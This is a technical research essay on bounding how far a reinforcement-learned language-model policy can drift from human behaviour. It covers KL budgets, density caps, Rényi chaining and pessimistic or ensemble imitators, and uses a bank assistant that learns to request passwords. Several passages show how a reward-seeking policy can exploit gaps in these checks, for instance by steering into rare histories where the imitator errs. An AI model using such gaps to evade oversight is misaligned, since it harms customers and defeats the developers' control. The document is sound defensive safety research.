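If the reward of the imitator's replies follows a bell curve, the best policy under the KL budget raises the average reward by √(2 · 4.605) = 3.03 standard deviations. The order-2 limit allows a gain of 2.75, and a cap of 100 allows 2.67, the average of the top 1%. The cap's gain is about 12% smaller than the KL budget's, but the cap lowers the maximum probability of an event that the imitator produces one time in a million from 38% to 0.01%. Best-of-100 gains 2.51, because it doesn't always find a reply in the top 1%.

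The cap lowers performance much more when good replies are rare, because it limits good and bad rare replies alike. If the imitator solves a hard problem in one reply out of 10,000, a capped policy can solve it at most 1% of the time, compared with 57% under the KL budget. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the developer wants to match a target policy, and a share s of the target's replies are ones it writes at least 2n times as often as the imitator does. Then, for some reward function, the average reward of best-of-n is at least s/2 below the target's. Conversely, if only a small share t of the target's replies have a ratio above M, about 9 × M samples are enough for best-of-n to come within t + 0.01 of the target's average reward.

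Success conditioning can change a policy less than its cap allows. In one of Russo's examples, an agent picks between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and starts by choosing each equally often. One round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible improvement, although the cap of 2 would allow it to always choose the better option.

A cap doesn't fix a bad reward either. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and keep only replies whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the quality, the average quality of the selected replies falls back to the imitator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit instead. In the heavy-tailed case,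 the bank's assistant would still rarely ask for passwords, but its replies would be no better than the imitator's.

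## Long sequences: adding up the bounds token by token

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, but the bounds so far treat each reply as a single outcome. From here on, H is the number of tokens in a reply (not an entropy), and a history s is the prompt plus the tokens already written.

### The chain rule for KL

A model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token given the history before it. The log-ratio for the reply is therefore a sum:

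ln( π(x)/β(x) ) = Σₕ ln( π(xₕ|sₕ) / β(xₕ|sₕ) ).

Average both sides over replies drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π‖β). For each term on the right, average first over the token xₕ with the history held fixed, which gives the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Then average over histories:

KL(π‖β) = Σₕ E_{sₕ∼π} [ KL( π(·|sₕ) ‖ β(·|sₕ) ) ].

This is the chain rule. It is exact, and the histories come from the first distribution, which here is the optimized policy.

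Raising a token's probability from 50% to 57% produces a divergence of about 0.01 nats. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the developer limits only the total, the policy can diverge by all 10 nats on a single token.

Limiting each position separately to 0.01 nats can still allow a large change over a long sequence. In the earlier coin example, 0.01 nats was enough to raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to 0.0016. If a policy does the same for an unwanted token at each of 1,000 positions, the token appears in 79% of its replies, compared with 0.1% of the imitator's.

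### The two sums use different histories

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, apply the same rule to imitation, where the histories come from the data. For the bank, the two guarantees are:

- ε = Σₕ E_{sₕ∼τ} [ KL( τ(·|sₕ) ‖ β(·|sₕ) ) ]
- b ≥ Σₕ E_{sₕ∼π} [ KL( π(·|sₕ) ‖ β(·|sₕ) ) ]

The imitation error averages over histories that humans write, while the budget averages over histories that the policy writes. If a history is common under π but very rare under τ, the imitator's error there barely affects ε. The budget doesn't measure that error either, because it compares the policy only with the imitator.

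For example, suppose the staff and the imitator both open one reply in a million with a certain phrase about verifying the customer's identity. After that phrase, staff always ask for a postcode and never for a password. The imitator was trained on few such replies and asks for a password half the time. Its divergence from the staff at that history is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but this adds only 0.0000007 nats to ε.

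Now suppose customers give high ratings to replies with this opening, whatever comes next. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy can use the opening in 76% of its replies. If it then copies the imitator, it asks for a password in 38% of all replies, even though reinforcement learning did nothing to encourage password requests. The budget also makes these requests harder to correct, because a policy that used the opening equally often but never asked for a password would need another 0.53 nats.

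The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues may be a similar case, since people probably write few transcripts with several empty replies. The training loss is therefore a poor measure of how well Mixtral predicts people after such replies.

A developer could collect the missing data by asking staff to continue the policy's half-written replies. The imitator's loss on those continuations would average over the policy's histories, and in the example the error would show up as 0.53 nats instead of 0.0000007. This would solve the problem with the histories, but the loss would still be insensitive to small additions.

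### Why Rényi divergence has no averaged rule

To see what happens at other orders, split a reply into a history s and its continuation. The definition of the Rényi divergence gives

exp( (α − 1) · D_α(π‖β) ) = Σₛ π(s)^α · β(s)^(1−α) · exp( (α − 1) · D_α( π(·|s) ‖ β(·|s) ) ).

The KL rule weights each history by π(s). Here the weight also depends on β(s), and the divergence after each history enters through an exponential. At orders above 1, a history that almost never occurs can therefore dominate the total if the divergence after it is large.

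Suppose the policy and the imitator reach a certain history equally often, one time in a million, and behave identically everywhere else. After that history, the imitator asks for a password with probability 10⁻⁹, and the policy always asks. The divergence after that history is 20.7 nats at every order. For the whole reply, it is:

| Order α | D_α(π‖β) over the whole reply, nats |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (KL) | 0.000021 |
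| 1.5 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 13.8 |
| ∞ | 20.7 |

For order 2, the sum on the right is almost exactly 1 + 10⁻⁶ · 10⁹ = 1,001, whose logarithm is 6.9. Averaging the order-2 divergence over the policy's histories would give only 0.000021 nats.

### Limits that hold after every history

Per-step Rényi bounds add up if they hold after every possible history. Mironov proves this for differential privacy, where an analyst may choose a second database query after seeing the answer to the first. If the first answer has a bound of ε₁ at order α, and the second has a bound of ε₂ at that order whatever the first answer was, the pair has a bound of ε₁ + ε₂ at the same order. The proof takes the formula above and replaces the exponential after each history with its largest allowed value, which then factors out of the sum.

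For the bank, if D₂ between the policy's and the imitator's next-token distributions is at most 0.01 nats after every history, then D₂(π‖β) is at most 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The software can enforce this per-token limit while the policy writes, because it can compute both distributions at each step. The weak triangle inequality would also need a bound on D₂(β‖τ), which the software can't enforce in the same way. The per-token limit for that bound would have to hold after every history the imitator can produce, including ones no human has written.

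The bounds can be tighter if the limit applies to probability ratios in both directions. Suppose that after every history, the policy keeps each token's probability within a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%, of the imitator's. Adding the max-divergences over 1,000 tokens gives a bound of 10 nats, which would allow a reply to become 22,000 times as likely and a one-in-a-million event to rise to 2.2%. But the policy can't raise every token's probability, because the probabilities at each step sum to 1, so increases and decreases partly cancel over a long reply. One of Mironov's composition theorems accounts for this and gives a tighter bound, under which the event's probability can rise at most about tenfold, to 0.001%.

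This is a strong guarantee for the policy's step, but it leaves the policy little room to learn. A policy under this limit could not correct even one token that the imitator usually gets wrong.

### A counterexample below order 1

Orders between 0 and 1 have the same problem, even though they give less weight to large ratios. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (October 2026) gave a counterexample for each of these orders in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*. They were studying how far a function of many independent variables can stray from its average, and asked whether a standard proof in that field still works with a Rényi divergence in place of KL. The proof bounds the difference between two sequence distributions one position at a time, then uses the KL chain rule to add up the pieces.

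Their reference distribution is n fair coin flips. The other distribution produces the same flips with probability 1 − s, and otherwise makes every coin land heads. With n = 1,000 and s = 0.1:

- The KL divergence to the fair flips is 69 nats, and it grows in proportion to n.
- The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is 0.105 nats, and it approaches a fixed limit as n grows.
- The transport cost is 2.5, and it also grows in proportion to n.

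Each way of pairing sequences from the two distributions gives some probability that the paired sequences differ at a given position. The transport cost is the smallest sum of the squares of these probabilities, over all positions, that any pairing can achieve. Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule show that this cost is at most half the KL divergence. Esposito and colleagues prove that no constant multiple of a Rényi divergence of order below 1 can replace the KL divergence in this bound, because the cost grows without limit while the Rényi divergence stays bounded.

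Averaging over histories also gives the wrong total at order 1/2. After a long run of heads, the next coin is almost certain to land heads, so its divergence from a fair coin is close to ln 2 at every order. Averaging these per-token divergences over histories and adding them up gives about 69 nats, but the true value is 0.105. In the rare-history example at order 2, the same procedure gave a total that was far too small.

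If the coins are independent in both distributions, Rényi divergences of every order add up, and Esposito and colleagues use this to get sharper bounds for sums. This special case doesn't apply to text, because tokens depend heavily on earlier tokens.

### How small the imitation error can be

A long reply also makes it harder to achieve a small ε. At a budget of 10 nats, ε must be below 0.000045 nats just to rule out a policy that shares no replies with humans. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that bears on this target. For one simple class of models and any method that picks a model from the class after seeing n examples, there is a human distribution in the class for which, with probability at least 25%,

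ε ≥ H/(4n).

With H = 1,000 and a million examples, this is 0.00025 nats, more than five times the limit. The class in their proof has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1.

1. There are two kinds of prompt. After the common kind, every token is a fair coin flip, whatever θ is.
2. The rare kind has probability 1/(2n). After it, each token is heads with probability 88% if θ = 1 and 12% if θ = −1.
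3. With probability at least one half, none of the n examples has the rare prompt. The data then contain no information about θ.
4. A learner that guesses θ = 1 does badly if the truth is −1, and the reverse. The safest choice is θ = 0, which treats the coin as fair and has an error of 0.328 nats per token in either case.
5. Over 1,000 tokens that is 328 nats. Multiplying by the rare prompt's probability, one in two million, gives 0.00016 nats.

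Step 5 gives less than the stated 0.00025 because the published proof uses a per-token error of at least 0.5 nats, when the error is actually 0.328 nats. With the correct value, this construction gives about 0.16 · H/n. The conclusion still holds, since 0.00016 is 3.6 times the limit.

Longer replies make the problem worse if the developer keeps the budget per token fixed, because the lower bound on ε grows with H and the limit on ε shrinks exponentially as the total budget grows. The next table uses 0.01 nats per token and the corrected constant. Its last column shows the number of examples below which the lower bound exceeds the limit.

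| Tokens H | Total budget b, nats | Limit on ε for guaranteed overlap | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 | 36 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.0068 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.000045 | 3.6 million |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0000000021 | 160 billion |

These figures are for a worst case in a model with one parameter, so they don't predict the error of a real language model. The rare prompt in the proof also becomes rarer as n grows, which keeps the learner from learning about it. If the prompt distribution stays fixed, then under the classical theory of maximum likelihood the error eventually falls to around d/n for a model with d parameters, without any factor of H. Chen and colleagues note that the error reaches this rate only after an initial amount of data that typically depends on quantities like sequence length, and that their lower bound shows this requirement can't be removed in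 general.

They also measured this growth by training small transformers on 512,000 examples of finding a path through a graph, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps. The KL divergence after training rose in proportion to the number of steps, but the coverage profile at convergence, which measures how much of the data the model gives far too little probability, did not depend on length. They designed the task to have this effect. In 5% of the graphs, the correct path followed a rule too hard for the model to learn, and the number of choices governed by that rule grew with the path's length. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but human text may contain a smaller or larger share of such cases.

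### Learning while writing

The lower bound applies to learners that must pick one fixed model from the class. Chen and colleagues show that a model can avoid it by continuing to learn as it writes. Their method takes a small training step on each token after it is written, then resets the model before the next prompt. Their bound on the model's KL divergence does not depend explicitly on length, although one term counts how many tokens are hard to predict.

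The two-prompt example shows why this works. After the rare prompt, an imitator can estimate the coin's bias from the tokens so far. If it uses Laplace's rule, its total error over 1,000 tokens is about 3.2 nats instead of 328.

Like the earlier counting imitator, an imitator that learns from the policy's own tokens also makes it easier for the policy to depart from human behaviour. Suppose the policy chooses heads on all 1,000 flips after the rare prompt. If the imitator keeps treating the coin as fair, the policy's divergence from it is 1,000 · ln 2 = 693 nats. If the imitator updates by Laplace's rule, the divergence is only ln 1,001 = 6.9 nats, which a 10-nat budget allows.

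### When no available model matches the humans

This section's learning bounds have so far assumed that some model in the class equals the human distribution. When none does, which is surely the usual situation for human text, researchers call the class misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how the error then depends on length, measuring it by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. As before, if staff never ask for a password, the imitator's rate of asking can't exceed this distance.

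With a matching model in the class, the distance after log-loss training is at most about 2 · ln(N)/n, where N is the number of models in the class. Length doesn't appear. (For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln N is about 11 billion, so the bound says nothing until the developer has more than ten billion examples.)

When no available model matches, length matters a great deal. If the best available model is at squared distance d, log-loss training can choose one at a distance of order d · H, up to the maximum. This happens because the two measures penalize different things. Suppose the bank has only two models to choose from, and replies are 1,000 tokens long.

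- The patchy model matches the staff exactly except on one question in a thousand, where it is wrong by 0.69 nats at every token. Its KL divergence is 0.69 nats, and its squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.002.
- The blurred model is wrong by only 0.0005 nats per token, but on every question. Its KL divergence is 0.5 nats. If its small errors are independent across tokens, its squared Hellinger distance is 0.235.

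If we choose by log loss, we pick the blurred model, and more data makes that choice more certain. Yet at most 0.2% of the patchy model's replies can contain a password request, while the upper bound implied by the blurred model's distance is 23.5%.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor is at most about H · ln(W)/δ, where W is the largest ratio of a human token probability to a model's and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a different test removes the 1/δ. The dependence on W can also be removed if the developer knows the demonstrator's token probabilities, which isn't possible with human staff.

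The factor of H is harder to avoid. For any method that fits the positions in order without revisiting earlier ones, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the error is at least of order H times the best possible. The best model's error in that case is only 2^(−H), so the result doesn't establish how large the error gets at realistic levels of mismatch. A method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor. It compares pairs of models by the probabilities they give whole sequences, using a bounded score so that a few badly predicted sequences can't decide the outcome. But it has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison, which is impractical for a large class of models. For a simple family of models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor under a standard cryptographic assumption.

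Xu and colleagues obtained different results by measuring the KL divergence over the whole sequence. Log-loss training then comes within a constant factor of the best available model, whatever the length, plus an error from limited data that grows with H. This is because the KL chain rule is exact, while squared Hellinger distance has only an approximate one, which can lose a factor of H. The table compares how the two errors depend on length, ignoring constants. N is now the number of candidate models for a single position.

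| | Squared Hellinger | KL over the whole sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor multiplying the best available model's error | H | constant |
| Error from limited data, same model at every position | ln(N)/n | H · ln(N)/n |
| Error from limited data, separate model for each position | H · ln(N)/n | H · ln(H·N)/n |

The factor of H in the KL column is unavoidable for methods that select a model from the class, since Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the constant can't be exactly 1. In some misspecified cases, any learner that selects from the class has a fixed chance that its error will exceed the best model's by order H/√n.

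They argue that KL is the better measure because more data can shrink the error that grows with length. That is a fair point about learning, but it helps less with chaining, because the constant factor multiplies the best model's KL divergence, which they acknowledge usually grows with length too. If the best available model is wrong by 0.001 nats per token, then ε is at least 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, however much data the bank collects. At ε = 1, the policy and the staff are guaranteed to have some replies in common only if the total budget is below 0.46 nats, or 0.00046 nats per token.

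## An imitator that never overestimates the human

A KL budget fails to protect against password requests because an ordinary imitator gives them more probability than the staff do. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the budget but replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, designed never to give an action more probability than the human does. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) adapts that design to create the pessimistic imitator, which takes the worst case over models of a person instead.

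### The minimum over plausible models

Like a Bayesian imitator, the pessimistic imitator starts with a class of models of the human, each with a posterior weight. It then chooses an action as follows.

1. Rank the models by posterior weight, highest first.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The models that remain are the plausible ones.
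3. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Call the result β_min.
4. If the plausible models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, ask a human to choose the action.

Suppose the bank has three models of its staff, and a reply can do one of three things.

| | Posterior weight | Solves the problem | Refers the customer elsewhere | Asks for the password | Left over for help |
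| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 70% | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 25% | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 3 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Bayesian average | | 76.5% | 22.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Minimum, α = 0.01 | | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Minimum, α = 0.1 | | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

With α = 0.01, all three models are plausible. With α = 0.1, model 3 is no longer plausible because its weight is below 10% of the total.

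If model 2 is correct, the Bayesian average overestimates how often staff solve the problem and how often they ask for a password. A policy that always asks for the password is 4.6 nats from the average, but infinitely far from either minimum. Model 3 can't make password requests possible under either minimum. It has no effect if its weight is too low, and otherwise it can only lower probabilities. The same is true of the modified programs in Theorem 1, which imitate people until something new happens and then maximize reward.

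The minimum is a worse predictor than the Bayesian average. With α = 0.01, its imitation error KL(τ‖β_min) is 0.23 nats, compared with 0.024 for the average. A developer who chose the reference by log loss would therefore wrongly choose the average.

### Keeping the true model in the set

The minimum never exceeds the human's probability as long as the true model of the human is plausible. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

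α < δ · w(τ),

where w(τ) is the prior weight of the true model. (This is Theorem 3 in the later paper by Cohen and colleagues.) The proof follows z, which is 1 divided by the true model's current weight.

1. When a human picks action a, Bayes' rule multiplies z by β(a)/τ(a), where β is the Bayesian average.
2. The human picks a with probability τ(a). The expected multiplier is therefore the sum of τ(a) · β(a)/τ(a) over the actions that the human might take, which is at most 1. So z doesn't rise on average.
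3. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w(τ) and doesn't rise on average has at most an α/w(τ) chance of ever reaching 1/α.
4. So with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), the true model's weight always stays above α. Any model with a weight above α is plausible, because all the weights together sum to 1.

If model 2 started with a weight of 25% and the developer accepts a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0025. If the bank instead started with a million equally weighted models, α would have to be below 10⁻⁸.

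Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator updates its weights only on actions that a human chose, so step 2 holds regardless of who chose the other actions. If the optimized policy's own actions also counted as evidence about humans, they could remove the true model from the set. Similarly, under Laplace's rule, repeated password requests made further requests more probable.

### Why the budget carries over

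Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues says that if the true model is always plausible, then for any budget b,

KL(π‖β_min) ≤ b implies KL(π‖τ) ≤ b.

The proof is short.

1. After every history, β_min gives each action at most the probability that τ gives it.
2. Multiplying over the steps, β_min(x) ≤ τ(x) for every whole reply x.
3. So ln(π(x)/β_min(x)) is at least ln(π(x)/τ(x)) for every x.
4. Averaging both over replies drawn from π gives KL(π‖β_min) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

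In the example with α = 0.01, a policy that always solves the problem is 0.51 nats from the minimum, 0.36 from the staff, and 0.27 from the Bayesian average. A budget of 0.3 nats from the average would therefore allow this policy, even though it is more than 0.3 nats from the staff.

The inequality in step 1 holds after every history, including those that only the optimized policy produces. This removes the mismatch in the previous section, where the imitation error was an average over human histories but the budget was an average over the policy's histories.

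We can also read the theorem as a case of the weak triangle inequality:

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β_min) + D_∞(β_min‖τ).

For an ordinary imitator, the max-divergence D_∞ is infinite if staff never ask for passwords but the imitator might. For β_min, the largest ratio to τ is at most 1 by construction, so its logarithm is at most zero and adds nothing to b. Two ordinary distributions could meet this condition only if they were identical. β_min can lie below τ everywhere only because it reserves some probability for asking for help. The imitation error KL(τ‖β_min) doesn't appear in the bound, and could even be infinite if some plausible model ruled out something staff do.

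The same argument works for a density cap. If π gives no reply more than 100 times its probability under β_min, then π also gives no reply more than 100 times its human probability. As with an ordinary imitator, a cap protects better than a KL budget against things that staff do only occasionally.

If the probabilities β_min gives to actions sum to Z, a policy that always acts has a divergence from β_min of at least ln(1/Z), or 0.22 nats in the example. If the models disagree enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at every token, the divergence over a 1,000-token reply is at least 10 nats, even if the policy gains no reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimized policy refuse to act. Giving unfinished sequences a utility of zero would encourage it to act whenever its divergence budget allows. They say that, ideally, it should ask a human for help whenever it doesn't act.

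Theorem 4 covers only the actions that the policy picks itself. If a human picks the rest, the combined system's divergence from the human can slightly exceed b. At any one step, the excess is at most the probability of asking for help, because KL divergence is convex. For example, a policy that copies β_min exactly uses none of its budget. With staff handling the remaining 20% of cases, the combined system solves the problem 74% of the time and refers the customer 26% of the time, which puts it 0.004 nats from the staff. It never asks for a password, because neither the policy nor the staff does.

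### How often the imitator asks for help

An imitator that always asked for help would match the human perfectly but be useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that their imitator asks less and less often. They study the imitator by itself, with no reward, in a setting that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start over after each episode. That assumption fails in their example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client.

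Let θₜ be the probability of asking for help at step t, and let k be the number of possible actions. They prove that

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ S, where S = k · α⁻³ · (24/w(τ) + 12).

The cubes come from the way the imitator learns.

1. If humans acted at every step, the weighted average of the top n models would converge to the truth. The expected sum of its squared errors over all time would be at most 6/w(τ) + 3.
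2. Each plausible model makes up at least a fraction α of one of these averages, so it must converge too. There are at most 1/α plausible models. This gives the factor α⁻³.
3. If all plausible models converge to the truth, so does their minimum, and the sum of the squares of the leftover probability is finite.
4. But the imitator sees a human action only when it asks, which happens with probability θₜ. This multiplies each squared term by θₜ.

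The bound forces the probability of asking towards zero but allows infinitely many requests. For example, θₜ = 1/√t satisfies a bound of this kind and gives about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

S is very large even for small problems. With three actions, w(τ) = 0.25 and α = 0.0025, it is about 20 billion. The limit on the number of requests in t steps is then S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), which is below t only when t exceeds S. So the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in human effort until the imitator has made 20 billion decisions. Since α must be smaller than w(τ), S grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(τ). The paper calls this a weakness and leaves open whether a better rate exists. It suggests letting humans act alone at first, to raise the weight of the true model. Raising w(τ) from 0.25 to 0.9, and α to 0.009, would reduce S to 160 million.

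The imitator did far better in the paper's one simulation. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature to be "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. With the simulation's α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, S is about 10⁵⁰.

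The simulation also shows this underestimation. At step 1,000, the plausible models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one set of features for the second client. The model with nearly all the posterior weight assigned it 22%, but the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the divergence from the imitator, including the human's help, to the human. If the true model is always plausible, then over t steps

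KL(imitator‖human) ≤ S^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(τ))² − ln(1 − α/w(τ)).

Log-loss training can't control the divergence with its arguments in this order. The divergence at each step is at most θₜ, so the bound on the cubes of θₜ limits the total divergence. Running the imitator eight times as long roughly quadruples the bound on the total, so the total can keep growing while the average per step goes to zero. The theorem requires that the environment and the human not react to who picked an action. For the bank, customers would have to respond to the same words in the same way whether a person or the assistant wrote them.

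The paper's main result bounds the probability of any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the human. The bound is zero if the human would never cause the event, but otherwise it is very weak. With the three-action numbers above and 1,000 decisions, the human probability would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ for the bound to fall below 1. A simpler inequality in the proof gives a tighter bound here. Each step multiplies the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's by at most 1 + θₜ, so 1,000 steps multiply it by at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

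### What the guarantee costs

All these results assume that one of the models is exactly right about the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and that they can't offer general guidance on estimating w(τ), which the developer needs to set α. They think it plausible that an approximately correct model would be enough, but leave the proof to others.

The exact method is also impractical. If the class contains every computable model, no computer can run the imitator. Restricting the class to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, but there are still far too many programs to check. Cohen and colleagues call a tractable approximation an open question, so they have no experiments on a policy trained near a pessimistic imitator, and the silent-teacher experiment tested only the problem that such an imitator is meant to solve.

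The system still needs human help after training. When the first message dated 2030 arrives, plausible models may make different predictions about how staff will answer it. If they do, the pessimistic system hands the message to a person, and it does so less often once staff have answered a few similar messages. So a bank that uses the assistant at night would need someone on call.

Some need for help seems unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximize its chance of avoiding irreparable mistakes. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class learnable in the standard online sense, their algorithm's query rate and its shortfall relative to the mentor both go to zero.

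The budget rules out good behaviour that people would never produce, as well as bad behaviour. Pessimism makes this limit stricter. If staff give an unusually helpful explanation in 1% of replies, a policy that always gives it diverges from the staff by 4.6 nats. If one plausible model puts the rate at one in a million, the measured divergence rises to 13.8 nats, which exceeds a 10-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit. They hope for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, and say they have no route to the best possible performance.

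### Ensembles as an approximation

A developer could train several imitators and use their minimum in place of the minimum over all plausible models. Cohen and colleagues say such an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. Where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant group of hypotheses that fit the data.

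The proof of Theorem 4 requires only that, for every reply, at least one member of the ensemble gives it no more probability than humans do. This is weaker than requiring a correct model, and a different member can meet the condition for each reply. If the lowest probability any member gives a reply is never more than c times the human probability, the policy is within b + ln c of the human, so a small violation adds only a small amount to the bound. But if the minimum can be 1% too high at every token, ln c is about 10 nats for a 1,000-token reply.

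Shared mistakes are the main difficulty. Ten networks that learn from the same staff replies, and differ only in their random starting weights, may all extrapolate to a new situation in the same wrong way. They also all give password requests some positive probability, say from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. A policy that always asks for the password is then 11.5 nats from the minimum, compared with at most 9.2 from the average. That exceeds a 10-nat budget, but a policy that asks in most of its replies could still stay within it.

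Research on copyright shows how a developer might argue for coverage. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a copyrighted work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is very unlikely to reproduce it, so the minimum of the two models' probabilities is also very low. Instead of asking for help, they rescale the minimum to sum to 1. This multiplies every probability by 1/Z, where Z in their construction is 1 minus the total variation distance between the models. Rescaling a pessimistic imitator in the same way would remove the need for help and change the bound to b + ln(1/Z), or b + 0.22 nats in the three-model example.

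Splitting the data would protect the bank against a password request that an imitator learned from a single contaminated transcript, but not against an error that both halves of the data lead to.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) provides an efficient way to sample from such a minimum. In the simplest version, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws a whole reply from it. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that reply, divided by the average probability across the models. Otherwise it abstains. The algorithm therefore outputs each reply with exactly its minimum probability. Allowing up to R attempts makes abstention rarer and multiplies the probability of any reply by at most R.

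Taking the minimum over the models' probabilities for a whole reply also loses less probability than taking a separate minimum at each token, since the minimum of several products is at least the product of the minima. The whole-reply minimum still can't exceed the human probability if one of the models is correct.

Kalai and colleagues usually average the lowest few probabilities instead of using only the lowest, because otherwise a single malicious model could make the system abstain every time. They tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. On 30 prompts, with up to four attempts each, the system never returned one of those images and never abstained. The test was small, and the malicious source was easy to catch because the other two gave its images very low probability. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that consensus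 sampling becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes them.

The larger obstacle for text is that models may overlap too little. Kalai and colleagues warn that the probability shared by even harmless language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. A system that uses the minimum of the models' probabilities would then almost always ask for help. The researchers expect more overlap for short, constrained answers and suggest designing models to overlap more.

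As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that uses an ensemble's minimum as the reference for a KL budget. Several recent methods use ensembles for related purposes:

- Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, train 16 language-model policies that share most of their weights, which adds only 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to memory use compared with a single policy. They pick a member at random for each reply to encourage exploration, so the system as a whole follows the average.
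- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum over an ensemble, but of estimated rewards. This is pessimism about what people prefer, and the reference policy stays the same.
- EnsembleDAgger, a method from robotics that *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses as a baseline, lets an expert take over when an ensemble of imitators disagrees too much, or when their average action is too far from the expert's. The expert has to supply an action at every step.

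POETS suggests that running an ensemble need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. But models that share most of their weights are likely to share mistakes, which matters more for a minimum meant to prevent disasters than for exploration.

A direct test would repeat the silent-teacher experiment with the minimum of several base models as the reference and check whether 10 or 20 nats are still enough for the agent to fall silent. If the models were all trained on similar web text, with the same blank templates and missing lines, they may assign similar probabilities to silence, and taking the minimum would then make little difference.
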